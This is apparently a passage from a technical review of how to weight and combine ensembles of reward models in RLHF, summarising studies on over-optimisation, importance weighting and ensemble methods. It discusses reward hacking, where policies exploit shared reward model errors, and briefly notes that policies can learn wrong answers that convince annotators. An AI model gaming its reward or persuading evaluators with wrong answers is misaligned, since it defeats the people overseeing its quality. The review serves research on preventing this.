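Under equal priors, the total weight of a group of near-copies, such as reward models that differ only in their random seed, grows with the number of copies, as it does for near-identical lattice fits. If the candidate set contains A and ten equally scored versions of B, exponential weights based on 500 comparisons give A only 0.21, instead of the 0.73 it would get against a single B. The ten versions share the rest, although together they contain little more information than one.

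The documentation of Stan, a program for Bayesian modelling, compares three weighting methods on four models of the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. The best model had a weight of 0.96 under WAIC, 0.86 under Pseudo-BMA+ and 0.99 under stacking. When the set included ten copies of one weak model, the best model's WAIC weight fell to 0.847, but its stacking weight was still 0.987.

In a normal-distribution test with 15 observations, Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. The forecast from Bayesian model averaging got worse as the copies took up more of the weight, while the stacked forecast stayed essentially the same. An exact copy gives stacking no new forecasts to choose from, because splitting a candidate's weight between identical copies doesn't change the combined forecast.

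Stacking can give zero weight to a model that is nearly a copy of another. In another of the Stan examples, two of three models of tool use in ten island societies made very similar predictions. Pseudo-BMA gave one of the two a weight of 0.19, and stacking gave it zero. In the logistic regression on reward differences, near-copies can make the weights unstable, so that one model gets a large positive weight and the other a negative one. Requiring non-negative weights or adding a small penalty on their size prevents this.

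Reward models trained from different seeds are not exact copies, and averaging them can remove some training noise. A simple solution is to average the rewards within each family of near-copies, score the average as a single candidate and then assign a weight to each family. This also makes exponential weights usable without special priors.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A reward model may be good at judging code and poor at judging medical advice. Developers can allow for this by letting the weights depend on the prompt:

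$$R(x,y)=\sum_j w_j(x)\,r_j(x,y).$$

Each model may add an arbitrary amount $c_j(x)$ to all its rewards for a prompt. These amounts still cancel when responses are compared, because they add the same total, $\sum_j w_j(x)c_j(x)$, to the reward of every response to that prompt. If the weights also depended on the response, the amounts would no longer cancel and could determine which response scores highest.

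Flexible weights need more data. Dividing 5,000 comparisons among ten topics leaves 500 for each. If the difference between two models' log scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across comparisons, the average difference on one topic has a standard error of 0.013. A real difference of 0.04 would usually show up, but one of 0.002 would not. Bhide and colleagues mention hierarchical stacking, which lets the weights vary with the input but reduces this problem by partly sharing information across inputs.

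Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, go further and use a single reward model for each pair of responses. Their system, BayesianRouter, works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs labelled as preferred and rejected, without a numerical reward. They developed it in these steps:

1. They ran four reward models on 50,402 pairs with known preferences and recorded which models chose correctly.
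2. They trained a small language model to turn each pair into a vector $h$, and gave each reward model $j$ a vector $v_j$. When two reward models disagreed, training raised $h^{\mathsf T}v_j$ for the correct one. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward models are the competitors.
3. During policy training, they treated each $v_j$ as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred on the value already learned. For every new pair, the router draws a random $v_j$ for each reward model and picks the model with the highest $h^{\mathsf T}v_j$. This method, called Thompson sampling, occasionally tries models whose strengths are still uncertain.
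4. The chosen model labels the pair, the policy trains on the label, and the router updates that model's distribution, using the policy's negative DPO loss as feedback.

Each label comes from one model comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary reward levels don't affect the labels. The levels would matter if a router scored individual responses with different models. Wu and Lu tested the system only with DPO and left methods that need numerical rewards, such as PPO, to future work.

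The first three columns of the table below compare the trained policy with the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge; the starting model would score 50. The last two columns show accuracy in mathematics and general knowledge. "Best single model" is the highest result of any of the four reward models on that benchmark, and LASER is an earlier router that picks one model for a whole batch of prompts.

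| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| LASER | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

BayesianRouter scored highest on every benchmark, beating the best single model by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The majority vote, which weights all four models equally, scored below the best single model each time. A developer could not have known beforehand which model would be best, but the result shows that equal weights can reduce quality when the models differ in strength.

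The router's advantage in accuracy was much smaller on unfamiliar data. Wu and Lu tested the version without online updates on pairs that at least one of the four models judged correctly. On pairs similar to its training data, the router's choice was correct 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On a different benchmark with 2,939 pairs, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%, a difference of eight pairs.

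Online updating is meant to help with unfamiliar data, but its feedback comes from the policy's DPO loss rather than from people. That loss is low when a label agrees with what the policy already favours, so a reward model that shares the policy's faults can look reliable. Wu and Lu recognise this risk but argue that trying several models moves the policy away from such faults, and that good reward models are more consistent and so produce lower losses over time. In a simulation on the same 2,939 pairs, online updating raised the share of correct labels from 87.92% to 88.23%, a gain of about nine pairs. The feedback therefore seems to carry some information about correctness, but new human judgements would test a router's choices more directly.

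### Choosing a rule

The rules in the table below are designed to predict human judgements. Rules that take the lowest reward in the ensemble or penalise disagreement are instead designed to make the reward harder to exploit.

| Circumstance | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| One candidate is plausibly the true process | Exponential weights from held-out scores or the PPIC |
| The best candidates' scores are within sampling error of each other | Pseudo-BMA+, or equal weights among those candidates |
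| No candidate is true, and the aim is to forecast choices | Stacking of probabilities |
| The policy needs a single reward to optimise | Logistic regression on reward differences, with non-negative weights |
| The set contains many near-copies | Average within each family, then weight the families |
| Candidates have different strengths, with hundreds of comparisons per topic | Weights that vary by prompt, pulled towards common values |

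## Predictive fit on the responses that optimisation produces

Held-out comparisons measure how well a reward model predicts choices between responses like those already in the data, which usually come from the starting model or from other language models. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the combined reward scores highly, and these can be rare in the data. With best-of-64, for example, 47% of the chosen responses come from the 1% of the starting model's responses that score highest, and 96% come from the top 5%. Among 5,000 held-out responses, only about 50 belong to that top 1%.

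In reward modelling, the weights affect which responses the reward models must later score, because they determine the combined reward that shapes the policy producing those responses. Lattice physicists don't have this problem because they generate their configurations before fitting, and the weights they give to the fits don't affect later configurations.

Let $S_j(\pi)$ be candidate $j$'s expected log score on comparisons between responses from policy $\pi$. The PPIC, WAIC, cross-validation and an ordinary held-out set can at best estimate $S_j(\pi_0)$, the score on responses from the starting model. The developer needs $S_j(\pi)$ for the optimised policy, but that policy does not exist until the developer has set the weights.

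### How a small average error becomes a large one

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one type, which it overrates by 10 points. If one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses is of this type, about two in 10,000 comparisons include one. Each of these comparisons adds at most about 10 to the total log loss, so the average rises by at most about 0.002, which is too little to notice in a held-out set of ordinary size.

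If we now optimise the policy with a KL penalty of $\lambda=1$ and assume that all other responses have equal rewards, the overrated type becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others and makes up 69% of the policy's output. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) concludes more generally that a reward model can have a small error on its training data and yet lead to a policy with high regret, which is the quality lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

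More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimisation as covariate shift, in which the inputs (a prompt with two responses) change but the probability of each annotator choice for a given input does not. If one setting of the reward model's parameters gave the right probabilities for every input, it would be best for every policy, and enough varied data from the starting model would identify it. If no setting does, the best parameters depend on which responses the policy produces, so even unlimited comparisons from the starting model can yield the wrong reward model for the optimised policy. The true-model assumption therefore affects whether more data helps, as well as the penalty in the lattice criteria.

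Accuracy would be a reliable guide if reward models made only random errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out the case of independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward has variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the noise $\sigma^2$, a fraction $d=\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ of any gain in learned reward is real on average. They solve the relation between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form:

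$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt d.$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $d=0.5$, and 65% to about $d=0.21$. Wen and colleagues compared this relation with actual reward models and found outliers. Reward models with similar accuracy could behave very differently under best-of-n, and with some choices of gold model the true reward fell noticeably for nearly all of them.

### Accuracy and the speed of learning

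A reward model can also rank responses correctly and still be a poor training signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is how much the reward varies between the policy's own responses to a prompt. When this variance is small, the gradient is small too, and the policy hardly changes. They prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, not on how far apart they are.

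The log score depends on the size of reward gaps, so it should detect part of this problem. But it only measures gaps between responses in the held-out set. A reward model may easily distinguish a strong model's answers from a weak model's and yet give almost equal rewards to all the responses the policy is likely to generate.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They varied the share of prompts whose training comparisons were on-policy, meaning that both responses came from the initial policy. The other prompts had off-policy comparisons, with responses from an existing dataset. A larger reward model labelled all the comparisons.

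| On-policy share of training prompts | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A developer who tested these models only on the dataset's responses would prefer the last one, which is the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that models like it trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, their term for over-optimisation.

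Razin and colleagues also added a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.111, made by compressing the gold rewards without changing their order. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. Across the experiment, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving the policy and may make it worse.

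Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in the reward even help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a more common mediocre response had 0.8, and all others had −1. Training on the true reward first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response, where it stalled. When they wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

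They also prove that errors on very improbable responses have little effect on policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. This is consistent with the example of the overrated response, because that example assumed an ideal optimiser. The probability below which their guarantee holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so a long training run can still reach rare responses.

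### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

*Helping or Herding?* reports the experiment closest to a typical candidate set. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, the researchers trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out summarisation comparisons, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Weights based on such scores would be almost equal or mostly reflect noise.

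The models' scores nonetheless differed on the responses that optimisation selects. Two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, in both summarisation and helpful-assistant tasks. Some of these differences may be harmless, because several of the 16 responses could be equally good. However, models with other pretraining seeds also scored the top response much lower than the model used to select it. In reinforcement learning, agreement between the models fell further, especially under a weak KL penalty.

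Wen and colleagues directly measured the link between reward model accuracy and policy quality. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the learned reward by the gain from optimising the gold reward itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Their reward models differed only in label noise, so the correlations may be weaker for models that differ in other ways.

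Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses did not consistently help in this experiment. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. The most informative comparisons were between very good and average responses for PPO, and between average and poor responses for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so it depends more on the ranking of the best responses. Calibration error had almost no correlation with policy quality. This makes sense for best-of-n, which selects the same response when all rewards are doubled.

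In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge policies trained with nine different reward models. They used each reward model to label responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained a separate copy of that model on each set of labels with DPO. Users who did not know which model had written each answer cast 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy on a separate set of human preferences correlated with the users' ratings at 0.77, while their scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, correlated negatively. Using each reward model's results in its weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, possibly because a policy can exploit any weak area. However, all the training responses came from the initial model, so the reward models never scored the responses that the policies learned to write.

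*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models under best-of-16 sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, accuracy helped identify the poor ones, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Even with a high-scoring reward model, results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

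Other recent studies also find that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to policy quality. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tried a version of accuracy that ignores an error if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average, since training moves the policy away from such responses anyway. This usually improved the correlation with policy quality, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons and finds correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and policy quality. A measure that also checked whether the reasons were right predicted policy quality much better. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended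 to make answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation of accuracy with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
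| Razin and colleagues | 5, plus an artificial one | Policy gradient | −0.28 on-policy, −0.51 off-policy |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Below 0.4 |
| *R-Align* | Models that give reasons | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies define policy quality differently and some report rank correlations. Still, accuracy predicts results well under best-of-n with few samples, which stays close to the starting model, and less reliably under reinforcement learning. It also predicts better when the reward models being compared include clearly bad ones. A developer choosing weights has usually discarded those already, and the remaining candidates may differ too little in accuracy for the differences to be informative. None of these studies tested weights based on log scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about the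 proposal.

### Reweighting the held-out comparisons

Statisticians correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the observations that are more common in the new situation. If a held-out item $i$ compares a response $y_i$ from the starting model with a fixed reference answer, its importance weight is

$$\omega_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each log score by $\omega_i$ before averaging. The mean of this average over repeated samples equals the expected score under the optimised policy if the starting model can produce every response the policy can. The weights $\omega_i$ apply to comparisons and are separate from the weights $w_j$ on the reward models.

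Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced a corresponding information criterion in 2000. For a model fitted with the same importance weights, it has the form

$$\mathrm{IC}_\omega=-2\sum_{i=1}^N\omega_i\log p(y_i\mid\theta^*)+2\,\mathrm{tr}(J_\omega^{-1}I_\omega),$$

where $p(y_i\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed choice. $J_\omega$ is the curvature of the weighted log score, and $I_\omega$ is the average of $\omega^2$ times the outer product of the unweighted gradient with itself. With equal weights, this becomes the Takeuchi criterion. If the model is correctly specified and the weights are unrelated to the gradients, the trace is the number of parameters times the mean squared weight. The penalty therefore grows as the policy moves away from the data.

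For best-of-n, the weights are easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ samples can be the winner. The weight is therefore $nu^{n-1}$. Since $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is

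$$\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

If the weights are unrelated to the spread of the scores, weighting multiplies the variance of the average by this factor. For best-of-64, the factor is $4096/127$, or 32.25, so 5,000 labelled responses give an estimate about as precise as 155 responses from the optimised policy would.

When both responses in a comparison come from the policy, its weight is the product of two such ratios, as Ackermann and colleagues show, and the factor has to be squared:

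| Samples | KL distance in nats | Mean squared weight | Value of 5,000 items with one sampled response | Value of 5,000 items with two sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2,188 | 957 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 605 | 73 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 32.25 | 155 | 5 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 128 | 39 | 0.3 |

With 155 effective observations and a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two candidates' average log scores has a standard error of 0.024. Model C, which scored 0.040 below A in the earlier example, would then be within two standard errors of A.

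Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy further than this. By Jensen's inequality, the mean squared weight for a single response is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ for any policy. At 10 nats it is at least 22,000, so 5,000 labelled responses are worth less than a quarter of one new response.

The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but brings back some bias. Ackermann and colleagues did this when they retrained the reward model during policy training, weighting its original comparisons towards the current policy. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold model. But they used an exponent of 0.001, which turns a weight of one billion into 1.02, so the comparisons counted almost equally.

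Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy after each stage, instead of from the starting policy, and much of the improvement seems to have come from this change. In a test with one random seed, it alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the retrained reward model brought the win rate to 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The experiment is good evidence for training in stages, but weaker evidence that importance weights can correct a large shift.

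### Responses with no labels

Reweighting can only use judgements that have already been collected. Suppose a type of response makes up one in a million of the starting model's output and half of the optimised policy's. A set of 5,000 responses from the starting model has a 0.5% chance of containing one. If it does, that response has a weight of 500,000 and almost entirely determines the weighted score. If it doesn't, the score leaves out half of the policy's output, however badly the reward model judges that half. The score would be correct on average over many data sets, but it can be far off on the one the developer has.

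Language models give every possible response some probability, so the formal condition for importance weighting holds here. In practice, the developer can check the average weight, which should be close to 1. In this example it would usually be about 0.5, a sign that half of the policy's output is missing from the data. Rescaling the weights to average 1, a common way of reducing the variance, would remove this warning.

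Developers also need to know the probability that the original model gave each response, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Many preference datasets mix responses from several models, and these probabilities are unavailable for some of them.

Another option is to adapt the reward model to the policy's responses without labelling them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does this continually during PPO and reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation set. Such adaptation may help a reward model generalise to unfamiliar text, but it provides no information about what people think of the new responses.

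### New labels in each round

The more direct solution is to ask people about the responses that the current policy produces. For a weighted set of reward models, each round would go as follows:

1. Optimise the policy against the current combined reward, but stop after a modest KL distance.
2. Sample new responses from this policy and have annotators compare them with each other and with responses from earlier policies.
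3. Score every candidate on the new comparisons before any of them trains on these.
4. Refit the weights on these comparisons and, if there are enough, retrain the candidates on the old and new data together.
5. Continue optimising against the updated reward.

Step 3 directly estimates $S_j(\pi)$ for the current policy, without importance weights. Comparisons with earlier policies are useful because a policy's responses become more alike as training proceeds, so choices between them become less informative.

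The number of labels needed depends on how small a difference between candidates the developer needs to detect. If the difference in log score between two reward models has a standard deviation of 0.3, reducing the standard error to 0.01 requires 900 independent comparisons, or 9,000 over ten rounds. For best-of-64, one label on a new response gives about as much information as 32 labels on old ones, so a few hundred new comparisons can be more useful than a large existing set. Older comparisons remain somewhat useful if the steps are small. After a step of one nat, labels on single responses from the previous round retain at most 37% of their information.

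The main drawback of collecting new comparisons is the time it takes people. Ackermann and colleagues call new comparisons costly and time-consuming, and developed their method to avoid collecting them. Training also has to wait for the annotators or continue with outdated weights. More frequent updates are not always better, since in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining it more often. They suspect this was because PPO's estimate of future reward, which they reset each time, was inaccurate at the start of each stage.

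Even with new labels, the weights always reflect the policy as it was before the next round of optimisation. Small samples also miss rare failures. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous, 900 comparisons between pairs of new responses have an 84% chance of containing none. If all the candidate reward models share an error, new labels may reveal it, but changing the weights can't remove it.

A reward model that developers keep updating may also become too specialised. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned reward functions can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. A developer who restarts training should therefore score the candidates again. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data may reduce the problem.

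New labels can't correct the annotators' mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is both the training signal and the standard for evaluation, so failures in training and evaluation are correlated. If a policy learns to give wrong answers that convince annotators, the annotators will prefer those answers in every round, and the reward models that favour such answers will gain weight.

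## How far a weighted ensemble limits over-optimisation

A weighted average of reward models is itself a single reward function, so a policy can exploit any error that survives the averaging. Suppose candidate $j$'s calibrated reward is the true quality $q(x,y)$ plus an error $e_j(x,y)$, leaving out amounts that are constant within a prompt. If the weights sum to one, the combined reward is

$$R(x,y)=q(x,y)+\sum_j w_j\,e_j(x,y).$$

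The weighted sum of the reward models' errors distorts the optimised policy just as a single model's error would, so averaging helps only to the extent that those errors cancel.

### How much error survives

Suppose that $J$ candidates have equal weights, that each has error variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two candidates' errors is $\rho$. The combined error then has variance

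$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

For five models with a correlation of 0.8, this is $0.84\,\sigma^2$, so averaging removes only 16% of a single model's error variance. More models of the same kind hardly help:

| Error correlation | Variance left with 5 models | Variance left with 20 models | Independent models that 5 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 1.7 |
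| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 1.1 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four actual reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They had to measure errors against another learned model. Noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

If every candidate has the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the share of that variance that survives weighted averaging is $\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_j w_j^2$. Equal weights minimise this share. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 84% with five equal weights and 100% with all the weight on one model, so even the worst choice adds only 16 percentage points. The choice of weights matters more if the candidates differ in accuracy or if some pairs share more errors than others.

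If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors, the weights that minimise the variance are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Take the three candidates from the earlier example, in which A and B predicted human choices about equally well and C did worse. Suppose that A's and B's errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, while C's have variance 1.44 and no correlation with the others. The possible weightings compare as follows:

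| Weights on A, B and C | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.57 |

The worst predictor gets the largest weight because its errors differ from those of the other two models. Exponential weights would give it almost nothing, because they depend only on each model's own score and not on the correlation between A and B.

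Stacking and the logistic regression on reward differences do better in this respect because they evaluate the candidates jointly on the same comparisons. The regression comes close to minimising the variance of the combined error, at least for responses like the held-out ones. It may assign negative weights. With two models, the less accurate one gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. If the developer requires non-negative weights, that model gets zero.

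A developer cannot estimate $\Sigma$ from the candidates' scores alone. If every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so the developer also needs an outside measure of quality, such as human labels. Independent noise in that measure does not harm the choice of weights, because it adds the same amount to the estimated variance of every weighting that sums to one. But a measure that shares errors with some of the candidates will favour them.

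### Ensembles under optimisation

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles of reward models directly. Neither study weighted its models by predictive fit, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $J$ rewards:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1J\sum_j r_j,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_j r_j,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\kappa\,\frac1J\sum_j\big(r_j-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

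The worst-case rule uses the lowest reward any model gives a response, and the variance penalty lowers the reward where the models disagree. Both are meant to stop a policy from exploiting one model that overrates a response. The mean protects less against this, since a single large error can still raise it.

Most ensembles consisted of five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and the gold reward. In a second version, 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and was optimised by best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples or by 3,000 steps of PPO.

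Under best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for a single model. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced the gold reward considerably.

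Disagreement between the models helps explain this difference. When PPO optimised the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5-fold during training, but with a variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. Without the penalty, the policy had evidently been moving towards responses that some of the models scored too highly. An ensemble of four models did almost as well as one of five, but an ensemble of three did noticeably worse.

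These results are encouraging, but using five models with different seeds and a synthetic gold reward may make the problem easier than it is in practice. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. It also varied how much the models had in common. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all five reward models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the seed used for learning preferences. In a pretraining ensemble, each started from a network that the researchers had pretrained with a different seed.

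The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best-of-64 summary to one from the starting policy. The ensembles used the mean.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million parameters | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

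At the two larger sizes, ensembles with different pretraining seeds gave at least twice the gain of ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. The choice between the mean, the median and more cautious rules mattered less. When the largest models were combined across pretraining seeds, the mean reached 90.0% and the minimum 88.3%. On this task, the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models, which fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who used even smaller models. These rules seem to help most when the individual models are unreliable.

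Reinforcement learning shows the limits of both kinds of ensemble. These are the rewards from the larger evaluation model on the helpful-assistant task, with reward models of 220 million parameters:

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretraining ensemble worked with a weaker penalty than the single model and reached a higher peak reward, but its reward still fell at even weaker penalties. The evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so its scores probably understated the problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged the outputs with a separate language model, they found more cases of quality falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

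They also identified five failures that every member of a pretraining ensemble shared:

- On the helpful-assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, against about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
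- Those summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

Neither averaging the scores nor taking the minimum can correct these failures, because all the models gave the unwanted responses high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

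### Cheaper ensembles

Running several reward models throughout training takes a lot of computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averaged the parameters of separately fine-tuned networks to produce a single reward model. A policy trained with it won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the reward model's training data, so the judge and the reward model could share faults that this result would not reveal.

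In their theory, which uses a highly simplified network, a feature that half of the training runs learn has a relative influence of 0.5 when one averages rewards and $0.5^2=0.25$ when one averages parameters. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence either way. Parameter averaging therefore suppresses errors specific to individual runs, including memorised labelling errors, but not errors common to all of them. It also requires the networks to share their pretraining, which excludes the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

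In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three output layers on one shared network and used the lowest of the three resulting rewards. This performed about as well as three complete reward models while using much less memory. Because the rewards stay separate, the method still provides a measure of disagreement, unlike WARM.

### What more recent theory adds

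Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy is optimised against the average of $n$ reward models, its true reward approaches that of the policy optimised for the models' long-run average, with a difference that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The policy therefore approaches the best one attainable at the given KL penalty if the long-run average equals the true reward, but when the models share a bias, it still converges to the policy that the biased reward favours.

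The theorem assumes that the models are independent draws from one distribution of training runs, that rewards are bounded, and that the policy is the exact optimum. Models of different sizes with weights chosen from data do not meet these conditions. The rate is also little help in judging how many models are enough, because the constant multiplying it can be very large. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the constant's worst-case value is about 22,000 at a KL penalty of $\lambda=1$ and almost a billion at $\lambda=0.5$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments of their own.

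Afrin and Shihab give explicit limits for best-of-$n$. If the combined error averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the combined reward overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The chosen response is worse than the best of the $n$ responses by at most twice this limit on average.

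With best-of-64 sampling and normal errors of variance 1, the limit on the overstatement is 2.88 for a single model. Five models with an error correlation of 0.8 reduce it to 2.64, and five with independent errors reduce it to 1.29. Going from 64 to 4,096 samples raises the limit by only 41%. The limit is also loose, since the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit in simulations with normal errors and 120 combinations of settings.

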